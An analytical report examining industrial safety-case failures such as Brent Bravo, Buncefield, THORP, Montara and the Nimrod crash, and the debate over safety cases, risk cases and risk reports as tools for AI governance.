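Britain replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates in 2006, mainly because of European law. A 2004 directive required member states to certify train companies and authorise the companies that ran the track. Part of each certificate was valid across the European Union, so a company could enter a second country without proving its management system again. A document that only Britain required would have made this harder.

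The change came less than seven years after Ladbroke Grove, but ministers had probably not lost faith in safety cases. The revised offshore regulations, which came into force in the same year, renewed the requirement for oil platforms.

European law is only part of the explanation. The directive let governments exclude metros, but Britain applied the new system to London Underground too. Ministers evidently didn't think the safety case was worth keeping there for its own sake, although a single system for all railways was also simpler.

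The change was smaller than the new name suggests. A train company still has to assess its risks, describe its safety management system to a regulator and obtain a certificate before it runs trains, but it no longer has to submit a single document arguing that its operation is safe. Engineers still write safety cases for new signalling equipment, under technical standards. An AI governance paper that lists railways among the industries that use safety cases is therefore out of date about train companies, though still correct about signalling equipment.

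### A patched pipe on Brent Bravo

On 11 September 2003 two men, Keith Moncrieff and Sean McCue, went down a hollow concrete leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform to replace a leaking patch on a pipe. Hydrocarbon vapour overcame them and both died. The Scottish judge who investigated, Harris, in *Fatal Accident Inquiry*, found that people on the platform and onshore had known about the pipe for ten months:

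- In November 2002 a technician found a 1 mm hole dripping oily water. The crew covered it with a piece of neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and two hose clips. This broke Shell's own standards, and the onshore engineers who should have approved the repair had no record of a request.
- In February 2003 the platform's inspector noticed that the approval was missing and wrote to a colleague onshore.
- On 17 August, during the annual shutdown, fluid sprayed from the patch. A supervisor's handover note a few days later described it as having "failed and is leaking badly".
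- On 4 September an engineer onshore asked for a new section of pipe within a month, giving the request the highest priority.

The men died a week later. By then corrosion had widened the hole to more than two centimetres. They had no permit to work. As on Piper Alpha, people had worked around the permit system. When a colleague offered to stand guard at the entrance to the leg, Moncrieff said he couldn't have a guard without a permit. Harris found that a permit would have required the crew to isolate and drain the pipe before anyone touched the patch.

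The valves that should have limited the leak also failed. An emergency shutdown valve had a three-year history of faults. In July 2003 two reviewers cancelled an outstanding work order for it because the valve itself, as distinct from the mechanism that moved it, was supposedly working. It failed another test in August, but Shell restarted the platform. The valve stuck open during the accident. Investigators found that the flap of a second valve had come loose and that a third had lost its seals. About 19 tonnes of liquid escaped into the leg, probably by flowing backwards through the pipe.

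Poor maintenance can disable several valves at once, much as one flood could disable both backup pumps at a reactor. An engineer who treated the three valves as independent would therefore have greatly understated the risk.

Two people died, but the accident could have been much worse. The vapour cloud reached about 6,280 cubic metres inside one of the legs supporting the platform. HSE and Shell both studied what might have happened if it had ignited. Harris thought that question fell outside the law governing his inquiry and belonged in a more general inquiry.

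The same law limited what the inquiry could say about regulation. The judge made findings on the improvised repair, the missing permit and the decision to restart with a faulty valve, but reached no verdict on Shell's safety case or HSE's assessment of it. This leaves open whether the case had described the hazard well. Shell had at least classified the pipe as safety-critical, meaning that its failure could cause or contribute to a major accident.

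There had been earlier warnings. According to a report reposted by the campaign website CorpWatch, a man named Campbell, who had worked on a 1999 review of Shell's safety management, said he had found dangerous equipment and neglected maintenance on Brent Bravo. The report included an allegation that managers had claimed 96% compliance while some emergency shutdown valves were not closing. Shell said it had responded to the review with a detailed improvement plan. If the allegation is true, a regulator would have learned very little about the valves from the company's figures.

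In 2005 Shell was fined £900,000 after admitting three breaches of safety law, including a failure to carry out a risk assessment, as Energy Voice reported. HSE inspected the platform again that year and found that maintenance of critical equipment was still far below standard, according to JOIFF's *Shell* (2008), a summary of a television report.

In a similar accident in 2017, a corroded temporary pipe on a neighbouring Shell platform, Brent Charlie, released more than 1,750 kg of hydrocarbons into one of the platform's legs. HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* describes it as the largest release reported that year. Nobody was in the leg at the time, which an HSE inspector called "simply fortunate".

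### The unexpected force of the Buncefield explosion

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot, north-west of London, and the vapour formed a cloud that exploded. The surrounding offices were nearly empty, and although more than 40 people were hurt, nobody died. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) calls it Britain's most costly industrial accident, at over £1 billion.

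The operator had two defences against overfilling, and neither worked. The tank's level gauge had stuck, as it had many times in the preceding months. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank became too full, but it was inoperable because staff had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. They didn't know what the padlock was for. So far, Buncefield resembles Brent Bravo, with a known hazard and broken controls.

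The explosion also revealed a gap in scientific understanding. HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1* states that no major hazard assessment of the depot before the accident would have anticipated such a severe explosion. Engineers knew from Flixborough that a vapour cloud could explode, but they expected a spill at an open petrol depot to cause a large fire. Investigators had to bring in experts from universities and industry to explain the pressures the explosion produced. A conscientious operator could have written a report that greatly understated the danger without an equally careful regulator finding anything wrong with it, because both would have relied on the same science.

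The barriers around the tanks also failed to contain the liquids. According to the Environment Agency, fuel, firefighting foam and contaminated water escaped from the site and polluted the groundwater.

HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulated the depot, also investigated the accident and prosecuted the companies. According to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. Investigating a site they regulated gave the agencies an obvious conflict of interest. The Health and Safety Commission reduced it by appointing the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, with Lord Newton as independent chair, to supervise the investigation. The board's report, *The Buncefield Incident*, calls this "a new departure in major incident investigation". The board was also asked to recommend improvements to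 the regulation of similar sites, so it could consider more than the faulty gauge and switch.

### Eight months of leakage at THORP

THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 its operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked 83,000 litres of the solution onto the floor of a sealed cell. The leak had begun at least eight months earlier. The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to the Engineering X case study *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*.

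The operator's safety case had considered leaks, but it assumed that staff would detect a leak and recover the liquid within a few days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. That assumption depended on working instruments and staff who responded to them. The Independent's *Damning report reveals series of safety lapses at Sellafield* quotes the official investigation, which described "an alarm-tolerant culture" in which staff routinely ignored alarms and left safety equipment broken. Staff eventually discovered the leak because the amounts of nuclear material entering and leaving the plant didn't match (World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*).

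The safety case's argument about the pipe had also gone out of date. Inspectors thought the pipe had probably failed from metal fatigue, because a suspended tank swayed when its contents were stirred. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* traces the swaying to inconsistencies in the design and to a change in operations around 1997 whose effect on the pipework nobody adequately considered. Someone revising the safety case for that change should have asked whether the pipes could bear the extra movement.

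Modern Power Systems reported that the operator's board of inquiry listed the safety case among the management systems with shortcomings. The board also described a "new plant" culture in which people didn't expect THORP to leak. This suggests that a safety case can do harm if staff treat its conclusion as a fact about the plant, because they may then explain away readings that contradict it. The board's description doesn't prove that the safety case caused this complacency, since people tend to trust new equipment anyway.

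The THORP leak was also partly a success for the safety case method, because the designers had included a second barrier in case the pipes failed, as a good safety argument requires. The cell's thick walls and steel floor held the liquid, and nobody was hurt. The accident closed the plant for a long time, but it was far less serious than Piper Alpha.

### The Montara well and its separate regulator

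On 21 August 2009 the drilling rig West Atlas was working at the Montara oil field, off north-western Australia, when a well blew out, releasing oil and gas uncontrollably. Everyone on the rig escaped. According to Lloyd's Market Association's *Lessons Learnt Montara 2009* (2025), the crew followed the rig's emergency plans. The operator, PTTEP Australasia, needed a second rig to drill a relief well, and it didn't arrive from Singapore until 11 September. The relief well reached the leaking well on the fifth attempt, and oil flowed into the sea for more than ten weeks.

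Energy News Bulletin reported that the official inquiry found the company's operation "did not come within a bulls roar of sensible oilfield practices". The plan for managing the well was inadequate, managers had little experience of the method they were using, and poor practice led to the failure of a cement barrier that should have sealed the well.

The well plan was not a safety case, which makes Montara hard to classify. The Northern Territory government supervised the well, while a national regulator, NOPSA, was responsible for safety cases. NOPSA took over regulating well plans only in April 2011, according to the Australian Government (2022). The inquiry rejected the Northern Territory's claim that it had administered the company's licence properly.

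A defender of safety cases can fairly say that the part of the system designed to protect the crew worked. But a blowout is among the worst accidents a drilling rig can have, so any argument that the crew was safe had to rely on the well being sound. Because separate authorities oversaw crew safety and the well, the safety regulator could examine the lifeboats closely while having little say over the well's cement.

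Australia later created a single regulator for safety, wells and the environment, and had a separate body administer licences, so that regulation would not conflict with promoting oil development. British dissenters had raised the same worry about the Department of Energy in 1980.

### How the five failures differ

The table asks the same questions of all five accidents.

| Accident | Had people identified the hazard? | Was the control working? | What the investigation revealed about the document or the regulator |
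|---|---|---|---|
| Ladbroke Grove | Yes | No; Railtrack had not convened the committee | HSE's head conceded that inspectors had trusted companies too much |
| Brent Bravo | Yes | No; valves failed and the men had no permit | The judge's findings cover neither |
| Buncefield | Overfilling, yes; the force of the explosion, no | No; the gauge and the switch failed | No earlier assessment would have predicted the explosion's severity |
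| THORP | Yes | Leak detection failed, but the cell held | The operator's board found shortcomings in the safety case |
| Montara | Yes | The barrier in the well failed, but the evacuation worked | The well plan was inadequate, and the inquiry rejected its regulator's defence |

The most common failure was that the control for a known hazard had decayed or fallen out of use. This happened in every accident except Montara, where the barrier seems to have been badly made from the start. A better-written safety case would have done little about a stuck gauge or a patched pipe. Someone had to visit the site and test the equipment, with the authority to stop work until it was repaired.

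Only Buncefield involved a hazard that experts at the time had missed, and even there a working switch would have prevented the accident. Discovering how violently the cloud could explode required experiments, which the investigators commissioned afterwards, and more inspections would not have revealed it.

None of the five accidents clearly involved an accurate safety case that nobody used. THORP comes closest, since staff might well have found the leak within days if they had followed their instructions. But the operator had also failed to think through the 1997 change, so its safety case was probably wrong about the pipework as well as neglected.

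Regulators were badly placed to check the companies in at least two of the accidents, because Railtrack had to judge its own customers and NOPSA had no control over well plans. Governments corrected both arrangements by changing who did the checking, which didn't require a new kind of document.

These accidents, like the Nimrod crash of 2006, show that a safety case does not always prevent disaster. None of the seven AI texts contains the claim that it does, but a reader could easily infer it from the statement that safety cases have "worked" in other industries.

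A list of accidents can't show that the regimes failed overall, because it leaves out all the sites where nothing happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime covers 500 sites for ten years and four of them have a disaster, which is one for every 1,250 years of operation. With those same four disasters, the regime would look very good if similar sites without safety cases had one every 500 years of operation, and harmful if they had one every 3,000.

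Inquiries also give a one-sided picture because governments hold them only after something has gone wrong. In the 1990s, one owner replaced mooring lines after questions from HSE. The replacement may have prevented a disaster worse than any of these five, but because there was no accident to investigate, it gets only a brief mention in an evaluation.

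## The Nimrod crash and the Haddon-Cave review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented it. He wanted to reform safety cases, and his "risk case" was a slimmer, more sceptical safety case under a new name. Writers on AI governance nevertheless cite his review as a warning about safety cases and as the source of an alternative to them.

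### How XV230 caught fire

The aircraft, XV230, had just refuelled in mid-air. Some fuel escaped into a dry bay, a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks, and ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the duct reached 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

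How the fuel got there is less certain. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports Haddon-Cave's view that a tank had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though a leaking pipe coupling remained possible. The uncertainty matters little for judging the safety case, because fuel from either source was dangerous only if it could touch the hot duct.

Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* traces the danger to design decisions in 1969, 1979 and 1989. The original designers put a hot duct close to fuel. Engineers later added a second hot-air duct for a cooling pack, and then modified the aircraft for refuelling in flight, which gave fuel a new way to escape. Someone who reviewed only one of these decisions could have missed the danger from all three together, but a safety case for the whole aircraft was a good opportunity to notice it.

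Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s were also warnings, but people had grown used to them because nothing terrible followed. A further warning came in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still being prepared. By then the RAF was flying its Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and kept postponing their retirement while the ministry cut budgets and reorganised.

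### Who wrote, advised on and accepted the safety case

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The project team was also BAE's customer, so it accepted BAE's work and then completed the case itself. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

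BAE left 40% of the hazards open, meaning that nobody had shown they were under control. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was one of them. BAE had not classified some hazards by severity, and many entries contained only a vague recommendation for "further work". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. According to Parallel Project Training, Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

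The project team then had to deal with what was left. It rated the risk of a fire at the hot duct as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. The RAF officer who had led the team admitted at the inquest that someone had made a mistake in the hazard assessment, which could otherwise have identified the danger. Had the team known in 2004 what it knew later, he said, it would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. (A BBC report of his evidence survives in an aviation forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.)

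The safety case also failed to address the missing fire suppression system in the dry bay. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the case, although the maintenance crews might have had useful information about fuel leaks. Very few people there knew the case existed. According to Haddon-Cave, the ministry's team signed off the supposedly completed case during a PowerPoint presentation.

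Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a "widespread assumption" that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork to get through. That explains why capable engineers might do careless work, but not why BAE withheld the number of open hazards from its customer. The review calls the production of the case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", which are separate faults that need different remedies.

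Haddon-Cave assigned BAE "substantial responsibility" for the failure, in a passage that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces. The ministry was also at fault. After an earlier RAF inquiry, the defence secretary apologised to Parliament for failings "for which the Ministry of Defence must take responsibility", according to the Ministry of Defence, and ordered the wider review. That review lacked the legal powers of a public inquiry, and it was based on ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Haddon-Cave still named the people he held responsible, including some within the ministry.

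### "Paper safety" and the proposed risk case

Haddon-Cave's complaint about "paper safety" applied to military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's. He thought they had become "positively dangerous", because having a thick document that concluded an aircraft was safe discouraged people from checking.

Many of his general criticisms concerned who wrote the documents and why. Project teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The consultants produced large volumes of text, sometimes to justify their invoices. They often worked from decades-old design records and ignored how the aircraft had aged. They wrote to comply with a rule and tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. He called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the writers argued that an aircraft was safe without asking what might make it unsafe.

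Other complaints concerned how people used the finished document. Readers had trouble finding the catastrophic hazards among the trivial ones. Auditors checked compliance with the process but paid less attention to the quality of the argument. The case then sat on a shelf, often out of reach of the crews it was supposed to protect. Haddon-Cave also warned that a diagram of an argument could become so complex that it gave false comfort.

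Haddon-Cave acknowledged that much of this was not new. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence at the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, years before the Nimrod crash. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Cullen wrote of "an existing tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic". Writers on AI governance who cite Cullen's 1990 report in favour of safety cases could usefully cite his later report as well.

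The military regime also differed from the offshore one. It dated only from 2002, according to Risktec, and the Nimrod project team both commissioned and accepted the safety case. An oil company had to satisfy HSE, whose outside assessors could refuse a safety case. Such assessors might have asked why 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were still open. Early offshore cases had some of the same faults, though, including sections that consultants had written separately. The Nimrod crash is therefore strong evidence of what can happen when a safety case isn't properly examined by anyone independent, but weaker evidence about regimes that have such a review.

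Haddon-Cave's first recommendation on safety cases was that the ministry should keep them, provided that it slimmed the documents down and brought the work in-house. He wanted one concise case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by a single register of risks. He also wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major part in writing it.

He also wanted to call it a "risk case", to emphasise that such documents "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". He defined it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British test). A team working to this definition would have had to ask what could go wrong and what it had done about it. But the name alone would not have forced BAE to close the open hazards, and a complacent team could claim "reasonable confirmation" as easily as it could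 claim safety.

Haddon-Cave supported the method more bluntly in his 2017 speech, calling safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management" when people used them properly. Some critics give the impression that he opposed them, because they report only part of what he found. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. It gives the Nimrod as an example and states that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave did include the outsourced safety case among seven steps that led to the loss, but he also found that the same exercise, done with proper skill and care, would have saved the aircraft.

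### What the ministry accepted and rejected

The ministry accepted most of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, at least in principle. It created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 to regulate the safety of military aircraft. The MAA External Audit Panel later checked progress and reported its findings in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The table shows what happened to the six recommendations about risk cases.

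| Haddon-Cave's recommendation | Ministry's answer in 2009 | Progress by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the safety case concept, but make the documents slimmer and have the regulator own them | Agreed in principle, but with the people responsible for operating the aircraft as owners | New rules in place; the panel did not examine in detail whether the documents were slimmer |
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected | No change of name |
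| Write them in-house | Agreed in principle, but industry would still supply the initial design safety case | New rules in place |
| Give front-line staff a major role | Accepted | Staff "increasingly involved" |
| Rewrite the regulations to match | Accepted | New rules in place, though people might take time to adjust |
| Adopt the new definition | Accepted for aircraft, but under the old name | Included in the MAA's regulations |

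The ministry rejected the new name but not the idea behind it. It argued, reasonably, that people across defence and civilian industry already understood "safety case" and that a second term could cause confusion. It added that "the intent will be achieved without the name change".

The change of ownership arguably mattered more than the change of name. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, so the MAA would have judged a document it was responsible for. Under the ministry's version, which is closer to the offshore arrangement, the commanders responsible for the aircraft own the case and the MAA audits it.

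Most of the progress by 2012 was in the regulations. Haddon-Cave had complained that auditors checked process and neglected substance, and the audit of his recommendations had a similar gap on the length of safety cases. The panel's evidence doesn't show whether a typical military safety case had become a better guide to danger.

Regulators use Haddon-Cave's criticisms to improve safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual on aircraft safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod and his review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, reproduces his list of shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

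### Leveson and confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor workmanship. In her 2011 paper she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to prove. Engineers given that task will collect favorable test results and interpret ambiguous ones generously. They would look in different places if asked to find out how the system could kill someone, so she wanted analysts to try to show that the system was unsafe.

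If she is right, shorter documents and better authors will help only a little, because the task misdirects people. Clymer and colleagues summarise another problem she raised, which is that safety arguments often leave out important threats and an evaluator may not notice. A well-organised document can make this worse, because the evaluator tends to spend the time checking the claims it contains.

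The Nimrod crash supports part of her argument. The belief that an old aircraft must be safe is a clear example of confirmation bias, and it could easily have led the project team to rate a fire hazard as tolerable. But BAE had identified the hazard and left it open. Hiding unfinished work from a customer is a different fault from sincerely misreading the evidence, and an analyst told to prove the aircraft unsafe could have done that job badly too.

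Tim Kelly, the York engineer, had answered part of this criticism before she published it. In a 2008 article he listed seven traps for people writing safety cases, and Haddon-Cave later endorsed the list. One trap was an imbalance of skills. A good safety case needs someone able to write it and someone able to attack its assumptions, and Kelly thought organisations too often lacked the second. Another was the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain away a defect because redesigning the system would cost too much.

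Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also advised authors to argue that the risks are controlled, without claiming that the system is safe, and to state where more work is needed. This reduces the pressure to reach a single flattering conclusion but doesn't remove it, because authors would also like to conclude that the risks are controlled.

### Recorded doubts and counter-cases

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, accept much of Leveson's diagnosis. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) calls complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in this kind of work. As a remedy, it proposes letting anyone attach a "defeater", a claim that expresses a specific doubt, to any part of the argument. The safety case's developers must then refute the defeater with an argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk.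 Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the developers answered it.

Here is how this might have worked for the Nimrod (the example is invented):

- The authors claim that fuel cannot reach the hot duct in flight.
- A maintenance engineer adds a defeater, saying that a tank might overflow during refuelling and the fuel might run into the dry bay.
- The authors test this by pumping dyed water through the overflow and looking for dye in the bay.
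- If they find none, they record the test as a refutation. If they find some, they have to change the aircraft, stop refuelling it in flight, or persuade someone to accept the risk of a fire.

A safety case with 40% of its hazards open would not count as finished under this rule. The rule depends on someone thinking of each doubt, which is a good reason to involve people like the maintenance crews at Kinloss. It also depends on the authors being honest about which doubts they have resolved.

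Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which are complete arguments for the opposite conclusion. They want authors to ask how much each piece of evidence should change a reader's mind, including whether it would fit the opposite conclusion almost as well. Thirty years of successful flying is a good example. Suppose engineers begin by thinking the duct is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Using invented figures, a safe duct would start a fire once in 1,000 years of flying by the whole fleet, while a dangerous one would start a fire every 50 years.

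- A safe duct would have a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without a fire.
- A dangerous duct would have a 55% chance.
- The 30 quiet years should therefore raise the engineers' confidence that the duct is safe from 50% to only 64%.
- If the refuelling modification of about 1989 changed the risk, only the 16 years or so after it count, and the figure falls to 58%.

An engineer who treated the aircraft's record as near-proof of safety would have been badly overconfident.

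Their last remedy is independence: people outside the project should challenge the argument. The Nimrod case shows how little nominal independence can achieve. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, but it heard from BAE that the work was complete and apparently believed it. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ's representatives fell into the same false sense of security as the project team. An outside reviewer needs access to the open items, time to read them and a reason to object.

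Nobody seems to have tested whether defeaters or counter-cases actually reduce bias. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli and others, asks how researchers could even tell when the process is going well or badly. Bloomfield and Rushby are also promoting their own method. Their proposals make sense as an answer to Leveson, but the original safety case also made sense as an answer to Piper Alpha.

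### Risk cases in AI proposals

Clymer and colleagues cite both Leveson and Haddon-Cave to support their proposal for risk cases. They want outside experts to write the risk case, and the two sides to exchange arguments several times before the regulator decides. They model these exchanges on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee meetings. They also suggest that regulators fund the experts, so that at least as much effort goes into finding dangers as into arguing for safety.

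Clymer and colleagues describe Haddon-Cave's aim fairly, but they borrowed his term "risk case" for a different idea. His risk case was a single document that insiders would write to show they were managing the risks, whereas theirs is a second document in which outsiders argue that the system is dangerous. Their version has more in common with the counter-cases of Bloomfield and Rushby, and it addresses Leveson's worry more directly than Haddon-Cave's would.

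Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the ministry rejected them. The first point is literally correct, but Haddon-Cave intended the risk case as an improved version of the same document, and his first recommendation was to retain the safety case concept. The second point is misleading because the ministry rejected the name but accepted most of the content, with changes to who would own the document and how much industry would contribute.

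In its answers to these recommendations, the ministry never considered commissioning opposing arguments from outside experts, so its decision gives an AI regulator almost no evidence about whether to do so. The Nimrod review also offers little support for Clymer and colleagues' particular procedure. They would do better to defend it on its merits, perhaps under another name.

Haddon-Cave also recommended that the ministry replace the definition of a safety case in its standard, and the ministry agreed to do so for aircraft. Both AISI and Feakins and colleagues later took the old definition from that standard. None of the authors who use it in the AI literature mention that the review recommended replacing it.

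### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI is close to Leveson's. He argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, because the company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would want anything it published to look as favourable as possible.

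The Nimrod is a good example of this second problem. The aircraft was already in service and in heavy demand when BAE began the safety case, so an honest finding that it was unsafe would have been very inconvenient. The problem should be smaller where a regulator can refuse permission, as HSE can offshore, because the operator then has a reason to fix the hazard and not only to describe it well. (It also gives the operator a stronger motive to make the case look good, so the regulator still has to read sceptically.)

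Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, failures to follow the company's own policies, interviews with employees, and questions on which there is too little evidence to rule out a risk. It might not estimate the overall level of risk. Experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and comment publicly on anything the company had removed. Ideally, these experts would write it themselves, with the same access as employees. This goes further than Haddon-Cave, who wanted to move the work from outside contractors to the people who ran the aircraft. Both wanted it done by people who would look for problems, but an RAF crew could die if the assessment is wrong, while an AI company's employees may have more to gain from a quick release.

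Greenblatt himself sets out the best reply, which is about the burden of proof. If a company has to make a safety case and can't, the natural conclusion is that it should not go ahead. If it only has to report the evidence, and the evidence is thin, readers may conclude that nobody has shown any danger. Companies can also avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that pointing this out would not stop them. His argument therefore depends heavily on there being no regulator with the power to block them.

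He still sees a role for safety cases, and suggests that a company could include one in the risk report for reviewers to criticise. This is close to the pairing Clymer and colleagues propose, although he would give the evidence more prominence than the argument.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that calling the document a risk report would much change what its authors wrote. In 2009, the ministry was similarly sceptical about the value of a new name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recently seemed to use the labels loosely. Sam Bowman of Anthropic gave a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* about a document that the company calls a risk report. Reviewers disagreed with some of its details but agreed that the company had shown the risk to be very low. Bowman said that Anthropic had committed to writing similar reports for all future models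 that advance the frontier.

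## Safety cases required by law and safety arguments drawn as diagrams

British companies wrote safety cases for regulators before researchers worked out how to draw safety arguments as diagrams, and most nuclear and offshore operators seem to have written theirs in prose. AI researchers often borrow the diagrams and cite the older industries as precedent. But the offshore accident record can't show whether diagrams help, nor can a study of diagrams show whether a legal regime prevents accidents.

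### How the argument became explicit

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes early safety cases for nuclear plant designs as essentially a "narrative" about the design and the reasons for it. (An assurance case is a safety case extended to other properties, such as security.) In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for its emergency shutdown, and the engineers preparing the safety case had no good way to deal with the computers in a narrative. They developed a "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. The research on arguments therefore began partly inside a regulated industry.

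The arguments in safety cases were still hard to find. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who had been studying industrial safety cases at York, reported that they always had to annotate a case to find its argument. They often found a convincing one, but wrote, in a passage Rushby quotes, that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

Researchers at York and at Adelard, a British consultancy, built largely on a model of everyday argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In it, a claim rests on data, and a "warrant" explains why the data support the claim. An argument can also include backing for the warrant, a qualifier (such as "probably") and a rebuttal (a condition under which the claim would fail). On the gas platform from the earlier example, the claim is that the crew can survive a fire. The data are that they need 60 minutes to get away and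 the refuge lasts 90. The warrant is that people who leave a refuge before it fails will live, and a rebuttal is that smoke might come in through the ventilation.

Two notations came out of this work. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The defence sector was an important early user. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, quotes a Ministry of Defence standard that required a software safety case to present "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence". By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases using GSN, according to a source cited by Feakins and colleagues.

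It is easy to merge the history of legally required safety cases with that of diagrammed safety arguments. A slide by Denney, in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, goes straight from Cullen's 1990 report on Piper Alpha to the UK Ministry of Defence's adoption of safety cases in a 2004 standard. But Kelly was quoting the ministry's software requirement a year before that standard. The ministry's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* traces the diagrams to academic work on the nature of reasoning, which had no connection to Piper Alpha.

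### One argument in prose and as a tree

An offshore operator might write the gas fire argument like this, with invented text and figures:

> Everyone on board can survive a large gas fire. In timed drills, people at the farthest workplace reached the refuge within 15 minutes. The manager needs up to 30 minutes to decide whether to evacuate, and boarding the lifeboats takes another 15. Fire tests and smoke modelling show that the refuge remains habitable for 90 minutes if the ventilation dampers shut. This applies to the current layout with no more than 120 people aboard.

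In GSN the same argument becomes a tree. An engineer would draw each item below as a labelled shape and join the shapes with arrows:

- Goal 1: Everyone on board can survive a large gas fire.
  - Context: The present layout, with no more than 120 people aboard.
  - Strategy: Compare the time people need with the time the refuge lasts.
    - Goal 2: Everyone can reach the refuge and board the lifeboats within 60 minutes.
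      - Solution: Records of timed drills.
    - Goal 3: The refuge stays habitable for 90 minutes.
      - Assumption: The ventilation dampers shut when smoke arrives.
      - Solution: Fire tests on the wall panels.
      - Solution: Computer model of heat and smoke.

In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, and a "solution" is a reference to evidence. CAE calls these claims and evidence, and uses an argument where GSN uses a strategy. The two notations otherwise differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, and Adelard's ASCE software can draw both. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis. A CAE author may write at length about why each step is justified, while a GSN author relies more on the diagram to show the reasoning.

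The tree makes two gaps easier to see. Only the drills support Goal 2, and they can show how fast people walk but not how long a manager will hesitate during a real fire. Nothing supports the assumption about the dampers. A careful reader could find both gaps in the prose, but might miss them in a case several hundred pages long. The tree doesn't show whether the computer model suits a refuge with a dozen rooms. An HSE specialist who asked that would have to read the report on the model.

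### Prose in nuclear and offshore cases

In 2003 Kelly wrote that existing safety cases "most typically" presented their arguments in free text. He listed some projects that had used GSN, including the Eurofighter and Hawk aircraft, submarine propulsion, the Jubilee Line extension and Swedish air traffic control. The list included no offshore platform or civil nuclear plant. He didn't claim it was complete, but he was promoting the notation and had good reason to mention two prominent industries if they used it.

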